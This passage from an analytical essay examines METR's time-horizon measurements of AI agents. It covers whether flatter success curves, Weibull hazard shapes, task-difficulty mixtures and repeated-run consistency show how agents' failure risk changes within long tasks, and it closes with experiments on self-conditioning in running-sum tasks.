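| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 54 min | 0.80 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 h 36 min | 0.87 | 20% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 h 45 min | 0.69 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 4 min | 0.61 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 h 9 min | 0.67 | 13% |

The seven models with horizons under six hours have slopes between 0.79 and 1.01, while the three with longer horizons have slopes between 0.61 and 0.69. If the difference is real, it is large enough to matter, because the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about twice as long with a curve as steep as o3's.

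However, Zhao published no error bars for these slopes and was not looking for a trend in them. The slopes also follow the length of the horizon more closely than the release date. GPT-5.3-Codex is newer than GPT-5.2, but it has a shorter horizon and a slightly steeper curve. This link with horizon length is a reason to suspect the measurement, because METR's suite runs out of tasks at the lengths where the curves become flat.

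### Why the longest horizons come with the flattest curves

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which is only two and a half times the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. Clearly distinguishing β = 0.9 from β = 0.65 on long tasks would require testing the model at about 16 times its horizon, where it would succeed 8% of the time if β = 0.9 and 14% if β = 0.65. For Opus 4.6, that means tasks that take eight days of round-the-clock human work. In Zhao's fit, GPT-5.2's horizon already exceeds 16 hours, the length beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

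With so little information from long tasks, the slope for a strong model depends mostly on how often it fails short ones. METR's fitting method is very sensitive to such failures. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on a task and the model fails, the penalty is ln 1000, or 6.9, compared with 2.3 if the curve had predicted 90%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore push the fit towards a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. For models near the limit of the suite, the same errors can produce both a low β and a long horizon, so the correlation in Zhao's table is partly a result of how the curves are fitted.

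METR's checks on Opus 4.6 show how much this matters. METR reported the effects as changes in the two horizons, and the slopes below follow from those:

| How METR fitted the results for Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 1 h 10 min | 12 h | 0.60 |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 1 h 16 min | 7 h 38 min | 0.77 |
| Corrected for noise, private tasks only | 1 h 1 min | 5 h 20 min | 0.84 |
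| One slope shared by all models | about 1 h 35 min | about 8 h 20 min | 0.84 |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | just over 2 h | 9 h | about 0.9 |

The last row counts the short tasks as passed, and this change alone moves Opus 4.6 from the flattest curve in Zhao's table to the middle of the steeper group. The model really did fail some of those tasks, so the row is not a better estimate of the slope. But it shows that the low β reflects trouble with tasks under 15 minutes at least as much as any special strength on long ones. A model that had learned to recover from errors late in a task should show its advantage on long tasks.

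The correction for noise also brings Opus 4.6 most of the way back to the shared slope. METR added random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. It put little trust in the exact figures, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the model's 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Zhao points out that the method overcorrects if the true lengths are scattered around the recorded ones, rather than the recorded lengths around the true ones.

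Noise in the task lengths can distort the trend because it affects generations of models differently. METR found that it lowers 80% horizons for all models but had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. The tasks labelled longest are the ones whose lengths METR is most likely to have overestimated, and only the strongest models pass enough of them for this to raise their 50% horizons. The same noise would therefore widen the gap between the two horizons more for the newest models than for older ones, making their success curves look flatter even if nothing about the agents had changed.

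The private-tasks row points to another weakness, the small number of long tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and a fourth in 86% of runs, while Opus 4.5 had passed those four between 0% and 50% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the results are legitimate, since the model does well on optimisation problems in general. But if a model is especially good at one kind of problem, and that kind is common among the long tasks, the right-hand end of its success curve will be higher.

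The opposite happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original suite, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. The model passed about 60% of those lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four hours, many of which were cybersecurity puzzles. This drop made its curve steeper and kept its 50% horizon to 59 minutes.

The choice of suite also affects the slope across models. All four models that appear on both suites in Zhao's table of leading models have flatter curves on the newer one. β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models on the older suite, but for only one of 20 on the newer. A trend line that mixed the two suites would show flattening from the change of suite alone.

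### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All these slopes are estimated on the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They estimated a separate ability for each AI but a single spline for all of them, which converts human time into difficulty for AIs. The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

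Fitting a straight line to a bent relationship gives different slopes depending on where a model's successes turn into failures. For models from the period of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, this happens among tasks of almost equal difficulty. Their success rates barely change across this flat stretch, and the slope of METR's curve fits neither the stretch nor the tasks on either side. For the strongest models, the straight and bent versions nearly coincide. So the bend can't explain why the newest models' curves look flatter than GPT-5's, but it does make comparisons between GPT-4's slope and GPT-5's unreliable. If anything, it would make the older models' curves look too flat and hide some later flattening.

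The spline is also the best evidence that the models' success curves share a shape. In March, METR fitted a separate spline to each model, and these predicted no better than its standard curve. When Nguyen and Fithian used a single spline for all 26 AIs, predictions improved on all 12 measures, even compared with the shared straight line. A bend that appears at the same task lengths for AIs of very different ability is more likely to come from the tasks than from the agents.

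The same curve shape fits the evidence well for models with horizons up to about five and a half hours. The curves for the three models with longer horizons look flatter, but noise, the lack of long tasks and the few failures on easy tasks would make them look flatter even if the shape had not changed. A real change as large as the one in Zhao's table is still possible, but METR would need many more tasks longer than a day to detect it.

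### Has consistency kept pace with accuracy?

Two agents with identical success curves can still fail in different ways. On tasks with a 50% success rate, one agent may always pass half the tasks and always fail the rest, while the other passes each task on about half its attempts. Retrying helps only the second agent. METR's agents are somewhere in between, though closer to the first. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on the fitted curve and chance, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, compared with the actual figure of 83%.

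Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents have become more consistent as they have become more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its tasks that earlier work had checked for errors. Each model attempted each task five times. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if all five attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if only three do.

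The researchers concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency of outcomes remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

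"Reliability" is broader in this study than in the debate about long tasks. The overall score averages consistency, robustness (such as coping with a reworded instruction), and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. An agent could become much better at finishing long tasks without its stated confidence becoming a better predictor of success.

Agents that fail a task every time also get a high consistency score for it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, lists results for all 15 agents. The least accurate agent passes 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, higher than ten of the more accurate agents. The five agents that pass between 44% and 53% of tasks score between 0.55 and 0.73. The four most accurate, which pass 75% to 80%, have the four highest scores, between 0.81 and 0.87. Consistency therefore does rise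 with accuracy above the middle of the range, and some of the apparent advantage of small models may come from failing consistently.

Even so, a score of 0.85 means roughly a fifth of the tasks had mixed results over five identical attempts. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where developers allowed it, but reasoning models kept their default settings, which may have made them look less consistent. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced.

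The study doesn't measure how long its tasks take people, so it can't show whether agents have become more consistent on long tasks in particular. The nearest substitute is GAIA's three levels of difficulty. For most models, consistency changed steadily with difficulty, rising for some and falling for others. Rabanser and colleagues had thought it might be lowest at the middle level, where success is most uncertain.

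## Can results from many tasks show how risk changes within one task?

METR's one-hour and four-hour tasks are different tasks, and no agent attempts just the first hour of a four-hour one. Even so, Hamilton (2026) took a κ below 1 to mean that agents get better as they work through a task.

Results from many tasks don't necessarily show how risk changes within one task. Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent, and these differences can make the fitted hazard fall even if the risk within every task stays constant or rises.

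### An example with easy and hard tasks

Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its hazard is 0.2 per hour on the easy tasks and 2 per hour on the hard ones. Both hazards are constant, so an agent that has worked on a task for four hours without failing is as likely to fail in the fifth hour as it was in the first.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Hard tasks' share of the successes | Pooled hazard per hour |
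|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.10 |
| 30 minutes | 90% | 37% | 64% | 29% | 0.72 |
| 1 hour | 82% | 14% | 48% | 14% | 0.46 |
| 2 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 3% | 0.25 |
| 4 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | under 0.1% | 0.20 |

The pooled hazard is the average of 0.2 for easy tasks and 2 for hard tasks, weighted by how many of the remaining runs are on each. It starts at 1.1 and drops to about 0.25 after two hours, because by then nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed. The agent works the same way in both hours.

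A Weibull curve through the success rates on 30-minute and four-hour tasks has κ = 0.57, close to the 0.6 that Ord considers typical of AI agents. Between those two lengths, the curve stays within four percentage points of the true rates. Anyone who fitted it would conclude that the agent's risk drops by about a quarter with each doubling of the time worked, even though the risk is constant within each task.

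The pooled curve still gives the right success rate for a two-hour task picked at random, so it is useful to someone who doesn't know whether their task is easy or hard. But it would mislead a developer who wanted to know how the agent behaves late in a task.

### An old problem in demography

Demographers have studied this effect for decades. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed methods that account for differences in how long people are likely to live. They found that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age, because the frailest people die first and the sturdier survivors lower the death rate at older ages.

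Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of people released from prison, who reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. This pattern could appear even if no individual's risk declined, provided there were two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a different constant risk. In their illustration, the high-risk group has a hazard of 0.06 and makes up 80% of the population at the start, while the rest have a hazard of 0.01. The overall hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 as the high-risk group shrinks.

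The overall risk can even fall while the risk in most individual cases rises. Divorce rates, for example, rise over the first years of marriage and then fall. Vaupel and Yashin reproduce this pattern with a population in which 95% of couples face a steadily rising risk and 5% face none. No couple's risk falls, and the overall rate declines only because couples who were never at risk make up a growing share of those still married. An agent's hazard could likewise rise within nearly every task while the hazard fitted across tasks fell.

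Ord saw in 2025 that this might apply to AI agents. In a footnote on tasks of mixed difficulty, he wrote that a constant hazard could hold for every task even if it wasn't visible in the aggregate, and that it was important to deal with this effect. He didn't return to the point in the post where he gave up the idea of a constant hazard.

Hamilton raised a different problem. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so he wrote of "task time/difficulty" instead of time alone. If an hour of a long task is riskier than an hour of a short one, success falls faster with length and the estimate of κ is higher, which is the opposite of the effect of mixing easy and hard tasks.

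### Why κ is only a lower limit

Zhao worked out exactly how much a success curve can reveal about the hazard within a task. In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty Z, and the agent's cumulative hazard on a task of length t is

Z × (t/s)^k.

A task with Z = 2 is twice as risky at every moment as a task with Z = 1. The within-task shape k describes a single task in the same way that κ describes the fitted curve, so the hazard falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The success curve is the average of exp(−Z(t/s)^k) over all tasks of length t.

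Averaging can lower the shape parameter but never raise it. At any point, the pooled hazard is the hazard of a task with Z = 1 multiplied by the average Z of the runs that haven't failed. This average can only go down, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail first. The pooled hazard therefore falls faster, or rises more slowly, than the hazard within any one task, so κ is at most k. κ equals k only if all tasks of the same length are equally hard. Similarly, Vaupel and Yashin point out in *The Deviant Dynamics* that individuals' death rates rise faster than the observed death rate of their cohort.

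Zhao shows that the success curve sets no upper limit on k. For any k equal to or greater than κ, some distribution of difficulties produces exactly the same curve. A κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.6), a constant one (k = 1) or a rising one (k = 2). In one simulation with a constant hazard in every task, the fitted κ was 0.53. Measuring the curve more accurately wouldn't distinguish between the three possibilities, because they can all produce the same curve.

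The same limit applies to METR's log-logistic curve, where k must be at least the slope, β. A slope above 1 would therefore imply a rising hazard in Zhao's model. But most of the leading models have slopes below 1, which are compatible with a rising, constant or falling hazard.

### How much do tasks of the same length differ?

Repeated attempts at the same task give some idea of how much difficulty varies. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If length alone decided how hard a task was, that figure would be about 60%.

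They conclude that a task's length, and even its general difficulty for AIs, doesn't fully determine how a particular AI will do on it. Their model therefore gives each pairing of an AI and a task its own success rate. If an AI has failed a task nine times, a tenth run adds little information, so the model gives repeated runs less weight.

Differences in difficulty also affect time horizons, especially at high success rates. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss (2026), who let each task's difficulty vary around the value expected for its length. The 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which its average success rate over all tasks is 80%. Moss found that this choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

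The earlier example shows how a few hard tasks can shorten the horizon. The agent's 80% horizon is 67 minutes on the easy tasks and 7 minutes on the hard ones, but only 13 minutes on the mixture. An average success rate of 80% means that 20% of runs fail, and failures on the hard tasks soon bring the total to that level.

However, Moss's factor of ten is not simply an error in METR's figures. METR fits its curve to the results from all tasks, so its 80% horizon already partly reflects the mix of easy and hard ones. Errors in the human times also make tasks look more varied in difficulty than they are, because a task looks unusually hard for its length if METR has underestimated that length.

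### What a second run adds

Zhao uses the agreement between repeated runs of the same task to estimate k.

If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does, so requiring two successes doubles the cumulative hazard. If the hazard is constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length also doubles the cumulative hazard. If the hazard rises as the task goes on, less than twice the length is enough, because the added time is riskier. If the hazard falls, the task must be more than twice as long.

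In symbols, the chance of succeeding twice on a task of length t is

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k),

and the right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task of length 2^(1/k) × t. This holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at every length. If S(t) is the single-run success curve and S₂(t) is the curve for two successes in two runs, then

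S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

On a chart where each step along the horizontal axis doubles the task length, the two-run curve is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k steps.

For the agent in the example, both runs succeed on 67% of the easy one-hour tasks and 2% of the hard ones, or 34% overall, which matches its single-run success rate on two-hour tasks. The shift is therefore exactly one doubling of task length, which correctly gives k = 1 even though the fitted κ was 0.57. If all the one-hour tasks had been equally hard, both runs would have succeeded on only 23% of them.

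Zhao also compares three agents with the same log-logistic success curve, with a slope of 0.8, but different hazards within tasks:

| Hazard within tasks | Shift in doublings (1/k) | Extra length with the same effect as a second run | Both runs succeed on tasks at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.4 times as long | 33% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 1 | 2 times as long | 36% |
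| Rising, k = 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | 43% |

Economists faced a similar problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work for a long time are less likely to find a job, either because unemployment itself hurts their chances or because the most employable people find jobs first. Observing the same person over several periods of unemployment helps separate the two explanations. Repeated runs of a task help in much the same way, but they provide less information because they all have the same length.

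Testing whether the hazard rises or falls doesn't require the Weibull formula. If the average hazard since the start of a task never rises, doubling the task's length can at most double its cumulative hazard, so the shift must be at least one doubling. A shift of less than one is evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard. It doesn't show that the hazard rises throughout a task, because the shift may differ at other lengths.

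### Results from METR's runs

METR's public data allow this comparison because its agents attempted most tasks more than once. Zhao analysed 33 models on the older suite, TH1.0, and 20 on the newer one, TH1.1. For each model, Zhao calculated a 95% interval for 1/k by resampling families of similar tasks. An interval entirely above 1 would indicate a falling hazard, and an interval entirely below 1 would indicate a rising hazard.

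Across more than 600 combinations of model and method, no interval was entirely above one. These combinations reuse the same runs, so they provide far less evidence than 600 independent tests would. Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence that there is none.

The results are stronger for the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Five models meet this threshold on the older suite and ten on the newer one. Runs launched together might fail for the same reason, such as a server problem, so the safest estimates use only pairs of runs from different batches. On the older suite, the intervals for all five models are below one. On the newer suite, only five of the ten models had enough of these pairs, and the intervals for three of those five are below one.

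| Model | 1/k on the older suite | 1/k on the newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

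Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the leading models' risk of failure rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded.

However, the result on the newer suite depends on how METR obtained the task lengths. Nine of the ten leading models had intervals below one when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. On the older suite, three of the five still did. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also change. Across all models on the newer suite, the median 1/k is 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times.

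Oddly, the figure for all the tasks together is lower than that for either group. The last median covers fewer models, which may explain part of the difference. But combining two groups of tasks with different success curves can also distort the estimate, and Zhao lists this as a possible cause, along with errors in the task lengths.

Another analysis of the same runs gives similar averages. According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that the ordinary 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which there is a 50% chance that all four of four runs succeed. With a constant hazard, it would be four times as long. In Zhao's model, a ratio of 2.3 to 2.4 corresponds to a 1/k of just over 0.6.

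Some of the estimates are surprisingly extreme. GPT-5's value of 0.30 on the older suite implies a k of about 3.3. If it had a 90% chance of completing a particular one-hour task, its chance of completing the task would drop to 36% if the task were an hour longer, compared with 81% under a constant hazard. Even the upper end of GPT-5's interval implies a drop to 68%.

Such a steep rise in risk during a task seems unlikely. It seems more likely that GPT-5 can do some tasks and can't do others, since it always passed or always failed many of the tasks near its horizon. If every task were like that, a second run would add no new failures, and 1/k would be zero.

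### What the results depend on

Zhao's conclusions about the hazard within tasks rest on several assumptions, and METR's data can't confirm any of them:

- Runs of the same task in different batches are independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together for some other reason, the estimated 1/k is too low, and the hazard appears to rise when it doesn't.
- Difficulty varies by the same amount among short tasks as among long ones. If it doesn't, the shift between the two curves partly reflects the change in the mixture of tasks.
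- METR's choice of which tasks to run repeatedly doesn't change that mixture. In one of Zhao's examples, extra reruns of tasks that are both hard and long raise the estimate from 1 to 1.14.
- The success curve is log-logistic.
- A long task behaves like a shorter one that continues. This is the prefix assumption, and it matters most.

To test whether runs were independent, Zhao checked if runs from the same batch agreed more often than runs from different batches. On average they didn't, but the test was weak, detecting a modest within-batch correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time in simulations. On the benchmarks in Princeton's reliability tracker, agents choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but take them in a different order, which is some evidence that an agent's runs aren't near-copies of each other.

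The log-logistic assumption is doubtful, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. When Zhao instead used a more flexible curve that only has to slope downwards, every interval included 1, so the data no longer showed whether the hazard rises or falls.

Errors in the task lengths are less of a problem for the finding that the hazard rises. Random errors in METR's measurements should make 1/k look too high, which would hide a rising hazard. A rough correction of the kind METR tried lowered the median 1/k for the leading models on the newer suite from 0.52 to 0.43, though it may overcorrect.

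Without the prefix assumption, even a correct estimate of k does not show how risk changes during a task. A k above 1 then means only that, across tasks, cumulative hazard grows faster than human time. One possible reason is that agents' errors build up as they work. Another is that METR's four-hour tasks are more than four times as demanding as its one-hour tasks from the first minute. Zhao accepts that METR's results are consistent with both explanations and that no statistical method can distinguish between them using these data.

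Zhao's paper is also a preprint by a single author, and AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, programming and writing. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results and takes responsibility for them. Readers can easily check the formula for the shift, which takes only a line to derive. The estimates from METR's runs are harder to check because they depend on many choices in the code, which Zhao has published.

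### What this means for the claim about size

Hamilton's finding that κ doesn't vary with model size may be due to METR's tasks. All the agents attempt tasks from the same suites. If the mix of easy and hard tasks flattens their success curves, κ will be below 1 for both small and large models, and it will change when METR changes the tasks. This would also explain why a slope shared by all models predicts new results so well and why the slopes shifted between METR's two suites.

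In the Weibull version of Zhao's model, κ equals k multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the tasks vary more in difficulty. If this number were the same for every model, a constant κ would imply a constant k. Hamilton would still be right that larger models don't change how risk changes within a task, though not that the risk falls.

But a task's difficulty depends on the agent. Developers can make a model much better at debugging and only slightly better at machine-learning research, which changes how much tasks vary in difficulty for that model. This change in variation could cancel out a change in k and hide it. Zhao's estimates of 1/k tend to be lower for models with longer horizons, which would mean k rises with capability. But Zhao doesn't interpret this trend, because a model's position relative to the range of METR's tasks could also produce it.

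The comparison with people has the same problem. If κ is 0.37 for METR's human testers and 0.6 for an agent, then k is at least 0.37 for the testers and at least 0.6 for the agent. A person's risk could therefore rise more steeply during a task than an agent's, even though the human κ is lower. Hamilton's explanation is that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later. This may be correct, but the two values of κ don't establish it.

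This makes κ a poor target for training. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour on every task, so κ is 1. If a change in training made half the tasks ten times riskier, the agent would match the one in the table of easy and hard tasks. Its κ would drop to about 0.57, close to the values Hamilton found, but it would be worse at half its tasks and no better at the rest.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can't by itself explain the improvement in the base rate, because newer models succeed on more of the same tasks.

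### Cutting one task at several lengths

Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each length. For example, researchers could take a task that requires four hours of human work and make two shorter versions, one ending after the first hour of that work and the other after the second. All three versions would begin with the same work, so differences between unrelated tasks could not be mistaken for a change in risk over time.

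If an agent completes the one-hour version 90% of the time, its success on the longer versions shows how its hazard changes:

| Hazard within the task | Success on the two-hour version | Success on the four-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.6 | 85% | 79% |
| Constant, k = 1 | 81% | 66% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 66% | 19% |

By a rough calculation, researchers would need a few hundred runs of the one-hour and four-hour versions to tell the falling hazard from the constant one. They could spread these runs over many tasks, as long as they compared each task only with shorter or longer versions of itself.

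Such tasks would be harder to design than METR's, because each version needs a stopping point where a program can score unfinished work. An agent might also fail the one-hour version but pass the two-hour one, because it would have repaired an early mistake in the second hour. Researchers could measure how often this happens by also scoring the longer runs at the earlier stopping points.

With the same set-up, researchers could insert an identical mistake into some runs of a task at the one-hour mark, leave other runs alone, and compare what happens next. If the agent makes more new errors in the runs with the inserted mistake, this would point to self-conditioning, a tendency to make more errors when the context already contains some. Researchers could also measure how often the agent finds and repairs the mistake, and whether it gets better or worse at this as the task goes on.

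## What happens to accuracy, step by step, when only the size of the model changes?

Comparisons between frontier models, like Hamilton's, can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training data, the amount of reinforcement learning and how long they reason before they answer. To see what size does by itself, researchers need models of different sizes from the same family and a task where they can score every step.

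### Newer models aren't always larger

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 broke the pattern and probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining alone under the old pattern.

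Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Post-training follows and includes the reinforcement learning that produces thinking models. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now perform as well as one that previously needed $200 million and $2 million. These are rough estimates, and they cover only the final training run.

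Epoch AI also estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than about three times GPT-4's training compute. Yet METR estimates that the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about two hours for o3. The extra training compute is unlikely to explain this roughly thirtyfold increase, so much of it probably came from better training methods and longer reasoning at run time. Training compute is also only a rough guide to model size, because a developer can spend it on more data instead of more parameters.

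### A running sum with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) compares different sizes of model within two open families: Qwen3, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion. To test how long a model can keep carrying out a simple plan, the researchers gave each model the plan and all the knowledge it needed.

The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total, without writing out any reasoning. Sinha and colleagues scored this in two ways:

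- Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far.
- Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that reports 40 instead of 50 and then adds 7 to get 47 has made only one error.

Task accuracy is a true survival curve here because every 50-turn run begins with a 20-turn run. The prefix assumption, which can't be tested with METR's data, therefore holds here by design. The runs also differ little in difficulty, unlike METR's tasks.

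All the models except the two with 4 billion parameters were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. In both families, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size, though Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law to so few sizes.

Part of the reason is that tiny differences in accuracy compound over many turns. If a model has a constant chance p of getting each turn right, its 50% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 turns at 99.9%. On a single turn, a test of 100 runs can barely distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

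A constant error rate doesn't fit the results, though. For accuracy to fall to 50% within 15 turns, the error rate must average at least 4.5% per turn, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. The first turn is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to copy a number from the dictionary. By turn 15, the total usually has three digits. In separate tests, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, but their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

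Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits whose errors average out. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over many answers from one smaller model, but the voting helped only slightly.

### Correct and incorrect histories

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. This could happen because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

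When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, but it fell less in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) had almost perfect accuracy. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scale largely solves the problem of long context, at least up to 100 turns.

A flatter accuracy curve doesn't show that size changes the shape of the hazard. Suppose a small model's error rate rises from 1% on the first turn to 20% at turn 100, and a large model's rises from 0.02% to 0.4%. On a chart of accuracy, the small model declines steeply and the large one looks flat, but both error rates have risen twentyfold. The large model has a lower base rate and the same shape, which is the effect Hamilton attributes to size. Researchers would have to count rare errors to distinguish this from a real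 change in shape. Sinha and colleagues made only 20 to 50 runs for the largest models, and even 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%.

Making the steps harder for stronger models would produce more errors to count. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with 100-turn dialogues whose difficulty it adjusts for each model. Accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when the models kept their full history, but held up when a verified summary of the current state replaced that history. The summary removes both the earlier errors and most of the text, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two causes the collapse.

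In the running-sum experiment, the more errors Sinha and colleagues put into the history, the less accurate the models, including the three largest, were at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. Turn accuracy gives credit for a correct update to a wrong total, so the decline means that the models were making new mistakes, not just carrying old ones forward.

Larger models were no better protected against self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues even write that it increases with size, though a model that starts out nearly perfect also has more accuracy to lose. A possible reason is that larger models are better at continuing patterns in their context, which helps when the pattern is a set of worked examples but not when it is a series of wrong answers.

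### Does thinking remove the effect?

When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. They offer two explanations:

- Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its habit of producing the most likely continuation of its context.
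- The software deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so it approaches each turn afresh. Its written reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

In the first explanation, the benefit comes from training. If the second is right, developers could get much of the benefit by changing what is in the model's context. Removing older turns did reduce self-conditioning in a non-thinking model.

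The evidence doesn't settle which is right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't stop self-conditioning, which suggests that training matters. But the researchers had to leave those models' earlier reasoning in the context, because the models stopped reasoning when it was removed, so the comparison changes both the training and the context. Training alone can't be enough, since the same Qwen3 models self-condition when thinking is switched off.

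Later work makes the protection look less complete. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the prompts of 11 reasoning models, on eight tasks that included mathematics, science and coding. The models did worse and their new solutions resembled the failed ones, even when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect. Performance fell most in small open models and less in frontier models. The small model GPT-OSS-20B got steadily worse when it repeatedly revised its own answers.

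The two experiments put different kinds of errors in the context. In the running sum, the wrong answers belong to earlier turns, and a thinking model can ignore them. In *Contextual Drag*, the context contains flawed reasoning about the same problem the model has to solve. An agent that has tried and failed to fix a bug is in a similar position.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a related effect in seven open models that answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. When the context contained wrong answers, the models often repeated one of them, and they became more likely to do so as the number of turns with wrong answers grew. They also became more confident. The researchers chose the wrong answers at random from the options, so the models were copying mistakes they might have been unlikely to make themselves.

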